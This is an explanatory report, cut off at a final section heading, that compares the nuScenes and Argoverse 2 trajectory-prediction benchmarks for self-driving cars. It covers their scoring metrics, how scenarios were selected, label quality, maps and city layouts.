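# The nuScenes and Argoverse 2 benchmarks for predicting the movement of road users, and how their difficulty differs

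## What is trajectory prediction, and how is a prediction scored?

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the task of predicting where the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around a vehicle will be over the next few seconds, based on their past movement and the road layout. Many groups used to test their methods on private recordings, which made results hard to compare, but public datasets are now used for much of this testing. Two of the best known are nuScenes, which the self-driving company nuTonomy released in 2019 with recordings from Boston and Singapore, and the Argoverse 2 Motion Forecasting Dataset, which a team centred on the company Argo AI released in 2021 with recordings from six US cities. Both use six-second forecasts, but a one-metre error means something different on each, and models can rank differently on the two. These differences come partly from the traffic and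 maps in the recordings and partly from the scoring rules.

### The task

Many self-driving systems work as a chain of modules. As *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a perception module estimates what is around the car, a prediction module forecasts what other road users will do, and a planning module uses those forecasts to choose a safe and comfortable path. A bad forecast does harm when the planner relies on it. Both benchmarks test only the prediction module. A model receives a recorded stretch of the past, and a program compares its forecast with what the road users did next. Researchers call this open-loop evaluation because the forecast doesn't affect how the car drives.

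Suppose a self-driving car (the ego vehicle) is tracking another car that is approaching a junction at 30 km/h and could go straight or turn right. Until the driver brakes or starts to steer, the car's past motion is the same in both cases. At that speed it covers 50 metres in six seconds, so the two possible endpoints are far apart, and no single path is a good prediction for both. *CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019), a paper from nuTonomy, points out that models that return a single path typically average over behaviours and can predict a path halfway between turning right and going straight, which no driver would take.

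Models usually handle this by predicting several paths, called modes, each with a probability, such as 70% for going straight, 25% for turning right and 5% for stopping at the line. The recording shows only the path the driver took. If the driver turned right, giving 70% to going straight may still have been reasonable, and one recording isn't enough to tell. Most of the difficulty in scoring forecasts comes from this.

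Models take much the same inputs everywhere: the past positions, speeds and headings of the target vehicle and its neighbours, and an HD map, which is a detailed digital road map with lanes and crossings. Some datasets add the state of the traffic lights. *Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) formulates the output as $K \times T \times 2$ numbers, which give two coordinates at each of $T$ future steps for each of $K$ modes, and a probability for each mode. One mode has 12 points on nuScenes, with two positions per second, and 60 on Argoverse 2, with ten per second.

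Much of the evidence comparing the two benchmarks comes from three neural networks, AutoBot (about 1.5 million adjustable parameters), Wayformer (about 16.5 million) and MTR (about 60.1 million). *UniTraj* (2024) put them in one software framework so that researchers could train and test them under the same rules.

### Errors in metres

Write $y_t$ for the recorded position of the target at future step $t$, $\hat{y}^k_t$ for the position that mode $k$ gives for that step, and $p_k$ for the probability of mode $k$. The minimum average displacement error takes each mode's distance from the truth, averages it over the whole horizon, and keeps the smallest result:

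$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k \le K} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}^k_t - y_t \rVert$$

The minimum final displacement error does the same for the last step only:

$$\text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k \le K} \; \lVert \hat{y}^k_T - y_T \rVert$$

A dataset's score is the average over all its target vehicles. If a model predicts more than $K$ modes, only the $K$ most probable count. The probabilities don't otherwise affect either number, so a model that gives the correct path a probability of 1% gets the same minADE as one that gives it 99%.

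The number of modes scored, given in the subscript, has a large effect on minADE. When Phan-Minh and colleagues tested one version of CoverNet on nuScenes, the same predictions had a minADE of 3.87 m with one mode, 1.96 m with five, 1.48 m with ten and 1.28 m with fifteen. Comparing a five-mode figure from one benchmark with a six-mode figure from another therefore gives the six-mode result a small advantage.

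minADE also depends on how the "best" mode is chosen. The formula above picks the mode with the lowest average error. *LANet* (2025) describes the Argoverse 2 convention, which picks the mode whose endpoint is closest to the true one, even for minADE. Suppose one mode has an average error of 1.5 m and ends 0.8 m from the true endpoint, while another has an average error of 0.5 m and ends 1.0 m away. The formula above gives a minADE of 0.5 m, and the Argoverse 2 convention gives 1.5 m.

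The most-likely error drops the best-of-$K$ selection and measures only the mode that the model itself rated most probable:

$$\text{FDE}_{\text{ML}} = \lVert \hat{y}^{k^*}_T - y_T \rVert, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_k \, p_k$$

The average-error version works the same way, and both equal the minimum errors at $K=1$. Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction*, prefer this measure because planning software needs precise, mutually consistent forecasts, and many planners act on only one. Those are fair reasons, but the measure is harsh at junctions. Where drivers split evenly between two exits, a model that assigns the correct probabilities will still be tens of metres wrong half the time. In practice, the two kinds of score differ widely. BANet, which won the 2022 Argoverse 2 forecasting challenge, had a final error of 1.36 m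 for the best of its six forecasts and 4.61 m for its most probable one.

### Misses, probabilities and the edge of the road

A miss rate turns distances into a yes or no. Both benchmarks use a threshold of 2 metres, and they apply it differently. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, the paper that introduced the dataset, count a miss when no mode ends within 2 m of the true endpoint:

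$$\text{Miss}^{\text{AV2}}_K = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \min_{k \le K} \lVert \hat{y}^k_T - y_T \rVert > 2, \;\text{ otherwise } 0$$

On nuScenes the whole path matters. As *GC-GAT* (2025) restates the rule, the test looks at the largest gap between prediction and truth at any step:

$$\text{Miss}^{\text{nuS}}_K = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \min_{k \le K} \; \max_{t \le T} \lVert \hat{y}^k_t - y_t \rVert > 2, \;\text{ otherwise } 0$$

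The miss rate is the share of targets with a miss. The nuScenes rule checks every step and the Argoverse 2 rule checks only the last, so for the same modes, every miss under the Argoverse 2 rule is also a miss under the nuScenes rule, but not the reverse. For example, a forecast that puts the turning car in the correct side street but has it brake a second too late can pass on Argoverse 2 and fail on nuScenes. Published miss rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable. CoverNet's best nuScenes result in 2019 amounts to a miss rate of 0.67 over five modes, while leading Argoverse 2 entries in late 2022 had miss rates near 0.2 over six. That difference reflects three years of better models, different traffic and a looser test.

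None of these scores checks whether the probabilities are any good. The review *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) sorts metrics on exactly this point, and places minADE, minFDE and the miss rate on the side that ignores confidence. The brier-minFDE is on the other side. It adds a penalty that depends on the probability $p_{\hat{k}}$ of the mode $\hat{k}$ with the closest endpoint:

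$$\text{brier-minFDE}_K = \text{minFDE}_K + (1 - p_{\hat{k}})^2$$

The penalty runs from 0, for a model that is certain of the right mode, to 1, for a model that gives it no chance. A model that splits its probability evenly over six modes gets a penalty of 0.69. By convention, the score adds this unitless penalty directly to minFDE, which is in metres, so giving the right mode no chance counts as much as one extra metre of error at the endpoint. That is a large addition now that minFDE is so low. The penalty made up 0.56 of BANet's score of 1.92.

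The off-road rate needs no recorded future, only the map. If $D$ is the drivable area around the target, then over $N$ targets

$$\text{off-road rate} = \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\, \text{mode } k \text{ of target } n \text{ leaves } D \text{ at some step} \,\right]$$

*Context-Aware Scene Prediction Network (CASPNet)* (2022) uses this version, which counts whole trajectories. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020) instead counts individual predicted points, which gives a smaller number for a path that leaves the road only at one corner. Anyone comparing off-road rates across papers needs to check which version each paper uses. The off-road rate is one of the nuScenes scores but not one of the standard Argoverse 2 scores.

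### How two models swap places

Return to the car at the junction, and suppose that it turned right. Two invented models each return six modes. Model A gives 70% to going straight, 10% to the right turn and 5% to each of four others. Model B gives 80% to the right turn, 10% to going straight and 2.5% to each of the rest. In both sets the right-turn mode is the closest to the truth, and its errors at one-second intervals are as follows:

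- Model A: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 m
- Model B: 0.3, 0.9, 1.8, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.1 m

One of Model A's modes follows the turn almost exactly but has a low probability. Model B gives the turn a high probability, but the predicted timing is wrong partway through. Model A's most probable mode, going straight, has an average error of 10 m and ends 26 m from the car's actual final position.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
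|---|---|---|---|
| minADE, 5 modes | 0.6 m | 1.4 m | A |
| minFDE, 6 modes | 0.9 m | 1.1 m | A |
| Miss, nuScenes rule | no | yes | A |
| Miss, Argoverse 2 rule | no | no | tie |
| brier-minFDE, 6 modes | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 | 1.1 + 0.04 = 1.14 | B |
| Most-likely average error | 10.0 m | 1.4 m | B |
| Most-likely final error | 26.0 m | 1.1 m | B |

The two benchmarks use different headline scores, so a model can lead on one and not the other. The nuScenes leaderboard ranks entries by minADE over five modes, as CASPNet's paper reports, while the main metric on Argoverse 2 is brier-minFDE over six modes. With the same predictions for the same car at the same junction, model A would lead on nuScenes and model B on Argoverse 2.

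Rankings on real leaderboards also depend on the metric, though the margins are smaller. Wilson and colleagues print the Argoverse 2 ranking as of 21 December 2022. Over six modes, QML had the lowest minADE (0.69 m) and GANet the lowest minFDE (1.34 m). BANet led on neither, but ranked first on brier-minFDE because its probabilities were better. On nuScenes, Phan-Minh and colleagues noted "big differences in method ranking depending on the metric". Their comparison included a "physics oracle", which extrapolates the car's current motion in four simple ways and keeps whichever result turns out to be closest to the actual path. It beat every neural network they tested on the final error of the most likely mode, with 9.09 m against 9.26 m for the best CoverNet. But on minADE over five modes, it had 3.70 m against 1.96 m for the same CoverNet.

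### Why best-of-K scores favour spread-out guesses

When a model makes six guesses and the score uses only the closest, the score does not penalise the other five. If all six are near the most probable path, the error is large when the driver turns. Moving one of them to the right-hand exit slightly increases the error in the usual case but reduces it by 20 or 30 metres in the rare case that the driver takes that exit. Thuremella and colleagues call the extreme version "shotgun" prediction, in which the guesses are evenly spread and uninformed, and one happens to land close to the actual path.

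*Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) shows that, for large $N$, a model gets the lowest best-of-$N$ error by drawing its guesses from a flattened version of the true distribution, approximately its square root. Thiede and Brahma checked this by simulation. They sampled 50,000 points from a bell curve and measured how close the nearest of 256 guesses came, drawing the guesses from the same curve raised to various powers. The error was lowest at a power of 0.5.

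The reasoning behind it is short. If a model draws $N$ guesses from a density $P$ in $d$ dimensions, the expected distance from an outcome $x$ to the nearest guess shrinks in proportion to $(N \, P(x))^{-1/d}$. Minimising the average of that distance over the true density $P_{\text{true}}$ gives

$$P(x) \propto P_{\text{true}}(x)^{\,d/(d+1)}$$

Along a line ($d=1$) this is the square root. Thiede and Brahma state the square root for any number of dimensions, but for endpoints on a flat road surface ($d=2$) the calculation gives a power of two thirds, which flattens the probabilities less. Suppose 80% of drivers at a junction go straight and 20% turn right, and the two groups of endpoints are equally scattered. The best-scoring model would place about 72% of its guesses straight ahead and 28% to the right (67% and 33% under the square root). A model that matched the true 80/20 split would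 score worse.

The theorem concerns many random guesses, while the benchmarks take five or six chosen modes, so only the direction of the effect carries over. Even the direction depends on which best-of-$K$ score is used. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, argue that minFDE can still favour clustered guesses: if most of the probability lies along one lane, several endpoints a few metres apart in that lane reduce the average distance. Under a miss rate, a second guess inside the same 2 m circle adds nothing, so the best set is more widely spaced. They demonstrated the conflict on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a third benchmark with an eight-second horizon, by extracting six trajectories in two ways from the same predictions of one trained network. Trajectories chosen to cover many places had a miss rate of 0.090 and a minFDE of 1.33 m, while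 those chosen for distance had a miss rate of 0.120 and a minFDE of 1.03 m.

The benchmarks' other scores partly address this problem. The off-road rate detects guesses scattered over pavements and buildings, but not guesses that run into oncoming traffic, because those are on drivable road. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* therefore adds an off-yaw rate, which penalises predicted points in lanes running the wrong way. Brier-minFDE penalises spreading probability thinly, but it uses the probability of only one mode. The score is the same whether the model divides the remaining probability among the other five modes over plausible paths or absurd ones. Thiede and Brahma proposed reporting the best-of-$N$ error together with the likelihood that the model's full distribution gives to the road user's actual position, but neither benchmark ranks its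 entries that way.

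## What does each dataset contain, and how were its scenarios chosen?

### nuScenes

The name nuScenes is short for "nuTonomy 1000 scenes", after the company that recorded the dataset. nuTonomy, which was founded by MIT researchers and is now called Motional, opened the world's first self-driving taxi service as a pilot in Singapore in 2016. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) report in *nuScenes Revisited*, a retrospective by current and former staff, that the company later recorded nuScenes with the same vehicles.

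nuTonomy wanted to improve on KITTI, a 2012 dataset with 1.5 hours of driving from one German city and labels only for objects in front of the car. It used two small Renault Zoe cars, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), and expert drivers steered them by hand. The aim was mainly to help with perception. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, the paper that introduced the dataset, defined benchmarks for detecting and tracking objects and left trajectory prediction to future work.

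According to the change log of Motional's *nuScenes devkit* (2018), the official software for reading the data, the full dataset came out in March 2019, followed by a detailed map in July 2019 and code for a prediction challenge in March 2020. Prediction remained a side task on nuScenes. In August 2021, Wilson and colleagues counted 18 public entries on its prediction leaderboard, compared with 194 for the first Argoverse forecasting dataset.

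Caesar and colleagues chose the nuScenes scenes by hand. They first selected 84 logs, or continuous recordings, with 15 hours and 242 km of driving. From these they picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes of 20 seconds each, about 5.5 hours in total. They looked for dense traffic, rare objects such as ambulances and animals, dangerous behaviour such as jaywalking, and manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes. They also chose some scenes to vary the places, weather and lighting. Fong and colleagues note that nuScenes is less useful for research on how to pick good training data automatically, because the duller material has already been removed.

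### Argoverse 2

Argo AI, another self-driving company, built the Argoverse 2 forecasting dataset for prediction from the start. Its predecessor, the first Argoverse forecasting dataset (2019), had 324,000 five-second scenarios from two cities and tested predictions only for vehicles, three seconds ahead. Three competitions on it drew more than 2,700 submissions from nearly 260 teams, but the best minFDE had hardly improved since early 2020. Wilson and colleagues wanted a task hard enough to separate good methods again, but not so hard that progress stalled. They doubled the horizon to six seconds, scored five kinds of road user instead of one, and favoured scenarios with unusual behaviour because "much of driving is boring". They also kept the download to 58 GB, compared with 1.4 TB for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, so that university groups could use it.

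Argo AI's fleet recorded the Argoverse 2 data in 2020 and 2021 during its normal work. The paper appeared at a conference in late 2021 and the data became available in March 2022, so some sources date the dataset to 2021 and others to 2022.

Argoverse 2 is a family of datasets whose figures are easy to mix up. This report concerns the Motion Forecasting Dataset, which has 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds. Argoverse's web page, *Overview*, lists its total length as 763 hours, which agrees with those figures. The Sensor Dataset has 1,000 scenarios of 15 seconds, with hand-made labels in 30 object classes. The Lidar Dataset has 20,000 scenarios of 30 seconds, which Argo AI chose by the same criteria as the forecasting data.

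### The two datasets side by side

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 Motion Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | nuTonomy (now Motional) | Argo AI |
| Original purpose | perception | prediction |
| Scenarios | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | 250,000 scenarios of 11 s |
| Total time | 5.5 hours | 763 hours |
| History | 2 s | 5 s |
| Horizon | 6 s | 6 s |
| Sampling rate | 2 Hz | 10 Hz |
| Cities | 2 (Boston, Singapore) | 6 (all in the US) |
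| Kinds of road user scored | 1 (vehicles) | 5 |
| Training, validation and test data | 32,186 / 8,560 / 9,041 vehicle examples | 200,000 / 25,000 / 25,000 scenarios |
| Source of the tracks | human annotators | automatic tracker |

Argoverse 2 is about 140 times longer than nuScenes in total, and it also gives models more of each target's past. nuScenes provides two seconds of history at 2 Hz, which is four earlier positions and the current one, while Argoverse 2 provides five seconds at 10 Hz, which is 50 positions. A car driving at 10 m/s moves five metres between two nuScenes positions, so if the driver has only just braked, the input may show no sign of it. Argoverse 2 represents the car's last half-second as five positions.

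### What counts as an example in nuScenes

The split sizes in the table count different things. Each Argoverse 2 scenario covers a separate stretch of time and has one main target. Each nuScenes example is one vehicle at one moment, so the same vehicle half a second later can be another example.

Phan-Minh and colleagues picked these examples for their CoverNet experiments by removing vehicles that were stationary or drove off the annotated part of the map. They did not rank the remaining vehicles by how interesting or difficult they were, so a car that follows its lane at a steady speed counts as much as one that makes a U-turn. nuTonomy then added the resulting split to the official software, where other groups could use it.

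Most vehicles in the recordings never become targets. Caesar and colleagues report an average of 20 vehicles per labelled moment, which gives roughly 680,000 vehicle sightings across the approximately 34,000 labelled moments in the training and validation scenes. About 50,000 of those sightings became examples. Parked cars probably explain most of the difference, along with vehicles that left the scene too soon.

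For their company's private data, Phan-Minh and colleagues dropped vehicles that stood still for the entire prediction horizon, and they describe the nuScenes filter as the same. A car that waits at a red light for all six seconds is therefore not a target, but one that pulls away after four seconds is. This means that a vehicle's inclusion depends on the future movement the model has to predict. A model trained on these examples can learn that every target will move within six seconds, which is not true of all waiting cars in real traffic.

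The labels for the official test scenes are not public, so Phan-Minh and colleagues used the official validation scenes as their test set, which gave 9,041 examples. They set aside part of the official training scenes for tuning their models, which gave 8,560 examples and left 32,186 for training. The three sets total 49,787 examples.

Wilson and colleagues instead list nuScenes with "41k" scenarios, without saying how they counted. The figure could be the 40,746 examples in the two parts of the official training scenes, or the 41,227 examples obtained by adding the 32,186 training examples to the 9,041 validation examples. Either way, it is a count of examples, not separate recordings, so comparing it with the 250,000 scenarios of Argoverse 2 is misleading.

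Examples in nuScenes overlap heavily. At eight seconds each, the 41,000 examples add up to 91 hours, but the whole dataset lasts only 5.5 hours. A car that stays in view for an entire 20-second scene can supply about two dozen examples, and two neighbouring ones share 5.5 of their 6 future seconds. A model that misjudges one unusual turn may therefore be wrong on many examples of the same event. The 9,041 validation examples come from about 150 scenes, so small differences between models on nuScenes are less reliable than they would be with 9,041 independent examples.

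Phan-Minh and colleagues saw signs that nuScenes was too small for some methods. CoverNet chooses from a preset list of trajectories, and a longer list should allow a closer match. They trained it on nuScenes and on a private dataset from Singapore with one million training examples. Lengthening the list from 208 to 1,937 trajectories lowered the five-mode minADE on the private data from 1.35 m to 1.16 m, but going from 232 to 2,206 raised it on nuScenes from 2.14 m to 2.62 m. They suspect the limited size of nuScenes is the reason. The private data also had a higher sampling rate and came from one city, so size may not be the only cause.

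### How the makers divided the data

nuTonomy tried many ways of assigning logs to the training, validation and test sets, and kept the one that best balanced night, rain and ordinary conditions, and Boston against Singapore. It seems to have worked. Fong and colleagues compared validation and test scores for published object detectors, and found a correlation of 99.7% on nuScenes, against 89.8% on Waymo's dataset and 82.4% on KITTI. That evidence concerns detection and not prediction, but it supports the common practice of reporting results on the nuScenes validation scenes.

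Argo AI randomly split its 250,000 scenarios into sets of 80%, 10% and 10%. With so many scenarios, a random split should balance conditions well enough across the sets.

In both datasets the training and test recordings come from the same areas, and often from the same streets. Fong and colleagues cite a study of map-building methods which found that more than 80% of nuScenes validation and test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. The figure for Argoverse 2 was 40%, though this probably describes the Sensor Dataset, because map-building methods work from camera images. Wilson and colleagues point out that many scenarios in the forecasting data can also take place at the same junction. A model can therefore do well partly because it has seen how people drive there. Fong and colleagues defend this overlap for nuScenes because a taxi service works in a fixed area and can learn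 it thoroughly, but the scores are still weak evidence of how well a model would do in a new neighbourhood.

Argoverse recently released the labels for its test scenarios because it is moving away from hosted evaluation servers. Researchers can now score their own models on the test set, but nothing prevents them from tuning those models on it, so readers have to trust that the group reporting a new test result did not do this.

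### How Argo AI selected its scenarios

Argoverse describes sifting through thousands of hours of driving to find the most challenging parts. Wilson and colleagues give the steps:

1. They started with fleet logs that carried tags for interesting or hard-to-forecast events.
2. They trimmed each log to 30 seconds.
3. A program gave every track in the log an "interestingness" score. A track is the recorded path of one road user.
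4. They cut out 11-second windows that did not overlap, and kept those in which at least one candidate track was in view the whole time. A 30-second log can supply at most two.
5. In each window, the candidate with the highest score became the focal agent, the main prediction target. Every other track that was in view for all 11 seconds and within 30 metres of the ego vehicle became a "scored actor", for tests in which a model predicts several road users at once.

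The score in step 3 combines five criteria:

- Object type. Rare road users such as motorcyclists get preference, so that there are enough of them for training and testing.
- Motion. Sharp turns, hard braking and strong acceleration score highly.
- Map complexity. Paths through junctions, lane changes and routes through complicated road layouts score highly.
- Neighbours. A path through a dense group of other road users scores higher than one on an empty street.
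- Relation to the ego vehicle. The program favours tracks that cross the route that the self-driving car intends to take.

Wilson and colleagues describe these criteria in words, without a formula or weights, so readers cannot reproduce the selection exactly from the paper. To check the score, they ran WIMP, a neural network for forecasting, on the test scenarios and found that its miss rate rose with the focal agent's score. The check used one model and only scenarios that the program had already picked, so it cannot show how much harder the dataset is than ordinary driving.

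The program scored whole tracks before they were divided into past and future. If a driver brakes hard in the last six seconds of a window, the braking raises the score, even though the first five seconds may look normal. The selection therefore favours scenarios in which something unusual happened over equally tense ones in which nothing did. Suppose that one driver in ten turns off at some side road. If turning makes a track three times as likely to get into the dataset, one in four of the drivers recorded there will turn off. A model that learns this rate will assign too much probability to turning on real roads. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, and the paper does not give the ones needed to work out the real size of the effect.

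### The same street under both sets of rules

A recording from a junction might show a car turning left across the ego vehicle's route, a second car driving straight on 15 metres ahead, and a pedestrian crossing nearby. A bus might also pass on a side street 60 metres away, in view for only six seconds.

In Argoverse 2, the turning car would probably have the highest score and become the focal agent. The second car and the pedestrian would be scored actors if they stayed in view for the full 11 seconds. The bus would only be part of the surroundings. In nuScenes, both cars would be equally weighted targets at each suitable moment in the scene. The pedestrian would not be a target because the benchmark scores only vehicles. The bus would not be one either, because it would not be in view long enough for a full example.

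The ordinary car therefore has no effect on an Argoverse 2 score that covers only focal agents, but it can account for half of the nuScenes score for this scene, or more if it stays in view longer.

In their comparison of datasets, Wilson and colleagues mark nuScenes as not "mined for interestingness". That is fair for its targets, which are moving vehicles that passed simple filters, but not for its scenes, which people chose for being interesting. The Argoverse 2 team was selective about both scenes and targets, so neither dataset is a random sample of driving.

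### Which road users count

nuScenes annotators sorted objects into 23 classes, from cars to animals. The prediction task uses only vehicles as targets, although a model can still take pedestrians and cyclists into account when it predicts what a car will do.

Argoverse 2 has ten object types. Five can move under their own control: vehicles, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. The other five are static, such as construction cones and bicycles without riders. All five moving types can be targets, but cars dominate. Wilson and colleagues broke down results on a beta version of the dataset by type, using a simple baseline that copies the futures of similar tracks from the training data:

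| Type of target | Examples | Share | minFDE, 6 modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 8,713 | 87.5% | 5.87 m |
| Pedestrian | 677 | 6.8% | 1.31 m |
| Bus | 439 | 4.4% | 5.59 m |
| Cyclist | 87 | 0.9% | 2.80 m |
| Motorcyclist | 39 | 0.4% | 5.07 m |
| All | 9,955 | 100% | 5.52 m |

Prediction errors are small for pedestrians because they move slowly. Including pedestrians and the other types of road user along with vehicles lowers the same model's average error from 5.87 m to 5.52 m, so a fair comparison with nuScenes should use only the vehicles. Wilson and colleagues caution that low errors don't mean pedestrian prediction is solved, since a small error for a pedestrian can matter more than a larger one for a car.

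Some types of road user are rare even among 250,000 scenarios. With 39 motorcyclists in the beta test, one extra miss changes the miss rate for motorcyclists by 2.6 percentage points. The final release is larger, but motorcyclists are still rare in it.

### Hand-made labels and automatic tracks

Prediction benchmarks treat the recorded path as the truth, so errors in the recording cause errors in the score. The two datasets contain different kinds of recording errors.

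For nuScenes, the labelling company Scale AI had annotators place a 3D box around each object at the keyframes, which occur twice per second. Each box has a position, a size and a heading. Software interpolated some of the boxes to save time. Scale AI ran several rounds of checks, which it did not document, and nuTonomy's own team then went through every track by hand. The team also rendered a video of each scene, which revealed several missing labels, and searched for vehicles with an odd size or the wrong heading.

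Some errors remain. For distant objects that no lidar points reached, annotators estimated distance from radar, sideways position from the camera image, and length from what is typical for that type of vehicle. Motional also lists a small number of boxes around temporarily hidden objects, whose positions are partly guesses.

Small errors in position become larger errors in speed. If an annotator places a car's box 10 cm too far forward at one keyframe and 10 cm too far back at the next, half a second later, the car's apparent speed is off by 0.4 m/s. That error is tolerable for a car at city speeds but large for a pedestrian.

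Training one model on both datasets also requires converting them to the same sampling rate. Caesar and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that the 2 Hz labels are robust to interpolation to 10 or 20 Hz. This is plausible for positions. If a car brakes at a constant 4 m/s², linear interpolation between keyframes misplaces it by at most about 12 cm. But the interpolated speed stays constant for half a second and then drops by 2 m/s at once. A model that takes speed and acceleration from interpolated tracks therefore gets inaccurate braking data, and one trained on smooth 10 Hz tracks may perform poorly when it encounters these jumps.

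Argo AI used a 3D tracking algorithm instead of annotators to produce the forecasting tracks from its fleet's sensor data, which made it practical to cover 763 hours. The team then removed short-lived tracks, smoothed the positions over time and resampled everything to exactly 10 Hz. Smoothing matters more at that rate, because two 10 cm errors in opposite directions, a tenth of a second apart, would distort the speed by 2 m/s.

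Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the tracks contain the errors typical of a real-time tracker. Common errors include tracks that break into pieces when a van blocks the view and nearby objects that swap identities. Focal agents are partly protected because they need an unbroken track for all 11 seconds, but their neighbours have no such requirement, and the average track lasts only 5.16 seconds. Many road users come and go within a scenario, but some of the short tracks are probably pieces of longer ones. A model therefore often has to predict the focal agent's path from incomplete data about the traffic around it.

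Wilson and colleagues expect a good forecasting method to cope with this noise. That is defensible for the input, since the prediction module in a real car also works with a tracker's output, and hand-cleaned input would make its task look too easy. But in Argoverse 2 the same tracker also produces the future path used to score the forecast, and the paper gives no estimate of the tracker's error in metres. An unknown part of even the leading minFDE, 1.34 m in late 2022, is therefore error in the labels.

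Processing a track after it is recorded can also leak information about later positions into earlier ones. If Argo AI's smoothing used later positions, the last few points of a target's history partly reflect what it did next. The paper does not describe the filter, so this is only a possibility. The interpolated boxes in nuScenes could have the same problem, because a box between two hand-placed ones depends on both. A model that learned to use this information would do worse on the road than on the benchmark, because a car on the road has no access to later positions.

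nuScenes labels give the length and width of each object's box, while the Argoverse 2 forecasting data gives each road user's position, speed, heading and type, but not its size. Wilson and colleagues suggest assuming a reasonable size for each type. This is fine for measuring the distance between two points, but less reliable for checking whether two road users' predicted paths would lead to a collision, because a delivery van and a small hatchback can both have the type "vehicle".

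## How do the maps and the surrounding scenes differ?

Both datasets supply an HD map because a car that has driven straight for the last five seconds will still turn when it reaches a bend, and only the map shows the bend. The two maps contain much the same kinds of information, but they cover different cities, whose streets differ more than the maps do.

### What the maps record

The original nuScenes map was an image showing only roads and pavements, at ten pixels per metre. nuTonomy's later map expansion added vector shapes, which are made of points and lines instead of pixels. Its 11 layers include lanes, lane dividers, pedestrian crossings, stop lines, car parks and traffic lights. Caesar and colleagues used human annotators to produce the maps. They also supply baseline routes, the ideal paths for a self-driving car on an empty road, and suggest that these could help prediction by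 narrowing down where a car is likely to go.

Argoverse 2 gives each scenario its own small map, which covers everything within 100 metres of the ego vehicle's path. If a city repaints a junction between two recordings, each scenario keeps the layout that was there at the time. The basic unit is the lane segment, a short piece of one lane. Wilson and colleagues list what the map records about each segment:

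- its left and right boundaries, as 3D lines rounded to the nearest centimetre
- the type of paint on each boundary, such as a double solid yellow line
- whether it lies inside an intersection
- which types of vehicle may use it
- the neighbouring segments to its left and right, if there are any
- its successors, which are the segments a driver can enter by continuing forward

The links between segments make up the lane graph. nuScenes has a lane graph too, but its lane shapes are 2D. Height matters mostly on hills and where one road passes over another. From above, a bridge and the road beneath it look like a junction, but the lane graph doesn't link them.

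Studies that run the same model on both datasets remove most of these differences. *UniTraj* drops the height, keeps the map within 100 metres and resamples the lane lines to one point every half-metre. The original points are about 1 metre apart in nuScenes and between 0.2 and 2 metres apart in Argoverse 2. This difference in spacing should hardly affect the results, because on a turn with a radius of 8 metres, straight lines between points 1 metre apart deviate from the true curve by less than 2 cm, and those between points 2 metres apart by about 6 cm.

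### Neither map shows whether the light is red

Neither dataset records the live state of the traffic lights. The nuScenes map marks only where the lights are, and the map attributes that Wilson and colleagues list for Argoverse 2 don't include them. In principle, a model could read the colour from the nuScenes camera images, although most prediction models use only tracks and the map. The Argoverse 2 forecasting data has no camera images.

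A car driving at 30 km/h, 25 metres from a stop line, will be 50 metres further on in six seconds if the light stays green, but will be standing at the line if the light has just turned red. Its past motion may be identical in both cases. Cars already waiting at the light are also hard to predict. If a driver accelerates at 2 m/s² once the light changes, the car will have moved 25 metres by the end of the six seconds if the light changes after one second, but only 4 metres if it changes after four.

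A model has to infer a traffic light's colour from other road users. A stopped car in the next lane or pedestrians crossing the road ahead suggest red. The five seconds of history in Argoverse 2 are more likely than the two seconds in nuScenes to show a queue braking or moving off.

Best-of-$K$ scores partly hide this problem, because a model can use one of its six modes to predict stopping and another to predict driving on. The error of the most probable mode reflects the problem in full. Missing traffic-light states are probably one reason BANet's most probable mode did so much worse on Argoverse 2 than the best of its six.

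### Cities and street layouts

About 55% of the labelled moments in nuScenes come from Boston. The other 45% come from three districts of Singapore: One North (21.5%), Queenstown (13.5%) and Holland Village (10%). Traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so left turns cross the oncoming lanes in Boston and right turns cross them in Singapore. A model trained on nuScenes has to learn both patterns from 32,186 examples. The difference also matters when a model is used in a city it wasn't trained on. In tests with *UniTraj*, the model trained only on Singapore did worst on average.

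Argoverse 2 was recorded in Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C., where traffic drives on the right. Its forecasting scenarios cover 2,220 km of distinct roadway. Wilson and colleagues give no such figure for nuScenes, but nuTonomy's cars drove only 242 km in the selected logs and often repeated streets, so nuScenes must cover much less distinct roadway.

Argoverse 2 also has more varied street layouts. Wilson and colleagues note that most roads in Miami follow a north–south and east–west grid, while those in Pittsburgh generally don't. On a grid, most turns are close to 90 degrees, so what a model learns at one junction partly applies to many others. In Pittsburgh the angles vary, so the model probably depends more on the map of each junction. The mix of traffic also varies between cities, with motorcycles and mopeds 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit.

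Intersections are common in both datasets. Caesar and colleagues found that most nuScenes data comes from intersections, and the Argoverse 2 selection program favoured paths through them.

### How crowded the scenes are

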